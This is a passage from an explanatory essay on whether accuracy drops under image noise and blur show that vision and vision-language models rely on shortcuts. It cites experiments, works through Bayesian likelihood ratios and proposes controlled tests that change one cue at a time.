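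Changed answers don't always lower accuracy, because some of the changes correct a mistake. But if a harmless shift can change a model's answers even when all its usual cues remain, noise can too.

Noise also damages the model's internal features more widely than we would expect if it disrupted only one fragile cue. Piórczyński and colleagues replaced a random part of the encoder's features for noisy pictures with the features for the clean originals. To recover half of the lost accuracy, they had to replace either about a third of all patches or 60% of the numbers that describe each patch. A superficial cue could also be spread over many patches, as the texture of a lawn is, but the result fits a general disturbance at least as well.

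Conversely, training on grainy images can keep the drop in accuracy small whether or not a model relies on shortcuts. Chandhok and colleagues presume that such training is why models resist common corruptions.

### Shortcuts that survive noise

Suppose half the photographs in a test show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that answers "cow" whenever the lower half of the picture is green, and "camel" otherwise, will be right 95% of the time. In a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels, the lower half has 401,408 pixels, so noise of σ = 0.10 changes its average greenness by about 0.10/√401,408, or 0.00016, which is about 1/25 of one grey level. Blur mixes colours only near the boundaries between them. The model's accuracy therefore stays at 95% under any noise or blur that leaves the grass green, but it falls to zero if every cow is on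 sand and every camel is on grass.

The example is artificial, but real networks make this kind of error. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described green hills with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

Vision-language models also have shortcuts that noise can't expose. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, where the edit changes the right answer, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures, but in 131 of those cases it gave the same number for the edited one. A model that answers "two" for every bird will still do so when the picture is noisy. The right number was often present inside the model, though. In about half of the cases where the model gave the expected answer, a probe could read the edited count from a middle layer with a probability above 50%.

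*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests a general reason for such failures, which is that models convert what they see into things that have names and neglect detail that has none. If that is right, a vision-language model's typical shortcut is a name such as "ostrich" rather than a superficial pixel pattern, and a little image noise wouldn't disrupt it.

### The opposite inference

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of test. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that relies on precise visual evidence should get worse under blur, and uses blur to test visual dependence. *Seeing without Looking* likewise holds that accuracy should fall in proportion to the damage to the image, and treats small losses as a sign that a model makes only shallow use of what it sees.

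The reasoning is sound for questions that can only be answered from fine detail. For other questions, a small loss in accuracy may just mean that enough of the picture is left to answer them. When *Seeing without Looking* blacked out exactly the pixels of the object that a question asked about, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that the object was there in 90% of cases, compared with 96% before. But this left the object's silhouette visible. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 74%, and replacing the object with a different one lowered it to 35%. The last result is the most worrying, because the right answer was now "no" and the rest of the scene still led the model to answer "yes" about a third of the time.

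Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures in seven steps, until even outlines were indistinguishable. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers never changed, and over 90% of those were right. They calculate that random guesses on a yes-or-no question would match the original answer at all seven steps less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes a new guess at each step. But a model that answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object would keep all its original "no" answers, roughly half of the total, and most of them would be right. Such a model could still be using the clean pictures well.

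A large drop and a small drop can't both be evidence for the same hypothesis. The probability we assign to shortcuts before the test is the average of the probabilities we would assign after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. If a large drop raises that probability, a small drop must lower it. People who see shortcuts in a large drop and people who see them in a small drop can both be right only because they have different shortcuts in mind. The first group means reliance on fragile visual detail, and the second means reliance on the wording of the question or the general scene.

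### How much a drop should count

Large drops are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for shortcuts, but they can still be evidence. Bayes' rule gives their weight. For a shortcut S and a large drop D,

P(S | D) / P(not S | D) = P(S) / P(not S) × P(D | S) / P(D | not S)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a large drop occurs in models with and without the shortcut. A ratio of 1 means the drop is no evidence for or against the shortcut.

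Nobody has measured these rates, but suppose for illustration that a large drop occurs in 60% of models that rely on a fragile texture, 10% of models that rely on the background, and 35% of models that do neither. If a model is equally likely to rely on the fragile texture or on no shortcut, the likelihood ratio is 60/35, or 1.7, and a large drop raises the probability of the texture shortcut from 50% to 63%. With the same starting odds for the background shortcut, the ratio is 10/35, and the probability falls from 50% to 22%. If the two shortcuts are equally common, a large drop occurs in 35% of the models that use one or the other, the same rate as in models that use neither, so it doesn't change the probability that a model uses a shortcut.

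The ratio rises if the test rules out reasons for the drop other than a shortcut. Suppose people answer the damaged pictures without trouble, the model has trained on similar grain, and its software doesn't magnify the damage. Large drops might then occur in only 10% of models without a shortcut. The ratio for the fragile texture would be 6, and the probability that the model relies on that shortcut would rise from 50% to 86%.

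Testing a model on more kinds of noise adds less evidence than it seems to. Gaussian, shot and speckle noise all add grain, and a model unused to grain will tend to fail on all three for the same reason. Three results, each with a ratio of 1.7, would multiply the odds by about 5 only if they were independent.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. That drop in performance was excellent evidence of a shortcut because the colours were still there and only the suspected cue had gone. Noise over a whole image can't remove one cue and leave the others intact.

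Changing one cue at a time can show whether a model relies on a shortcut. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) notes that blur and noise damage detail but leave colour, while turning a picture grey removes colour but leaves detail. A model that recognises cows by green ground would pass the noise test and do badly on grey pictures, whereas a model that examines the animal's head would probably do the reverse. *Spawrious* (2023) recommends fully reversing the misleading link between class and background, so that each class appears on a background that used to go with another. It accepts that people use context too, and calls a background cue harmful only if it can produce the answer when the object is absent.

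The table gives the loss one would expect from four simple rules in the task of telling cows from camels.

| The model goes by | Noise everywhere | Backgrounds exchanged | Animals made plain grey | Picture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ground | small | large | small | large |
| Texture of the coat alone | large | small | large | large |
| Shape and texture, weighted for clean pictures | large | small | moderate | large |
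| Wording of the question | none | none | none | none |

A test that uses only noise can't distinguish between the two rules that use texture, and the two rules that ignore the animal score best on it. Any two of the four rules differ in at least one of the other columns.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares a model's accuracy under five conditions: the real image, a blank one, the same pixels in shuffled order, no image, and a similar-looking image of something else. Shuffling keeps the overall brightness and colours but destroys every shape. The similar image is the hardest test because it looks like a normal case but doesn't support the original answer. Comparing the conditions separates the accuracy that comes from the image from the accuracy that comes from the text.

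*Chimera* (2025) tests for shortcuts in diagram understanding without using noise. One sign it uses is that a model does worse at recognising what a diagram contains than at answering harder questions about it, which suggests that the model answers from memory. The paper estimates such recall at roughly 5% and calls it moderate.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of classic optical illusions, describes a reliable model as one that changes its response when an edit reverses the correct answer and keeps it when the edit doesn't. Noise tests check only whether the model keeps its response, so a model that never changes its response gets a perfect score.

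Researchers could combine the two ideas by taking pairs such as the ordinary and the three-legged ostrich, keeping those that a model answers correctly when clean, and adding noise that doesn't stop people from answering correctly. If the model begins to answer "two" for the three-legged bird but still counts the ordinary bird's legs correctly, it is relying on the usual number of legs for a bird. If its wrong answers for both birds are scattered across different numbers, it can probably no longer detect the legs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* already sorts mistakes similarly, into missed objects, wrong details about the right object, and answers that merely fit the expected scene. A rise in the last group under noise would be much better evidence of a shortcut than an equal fall in accuracy.
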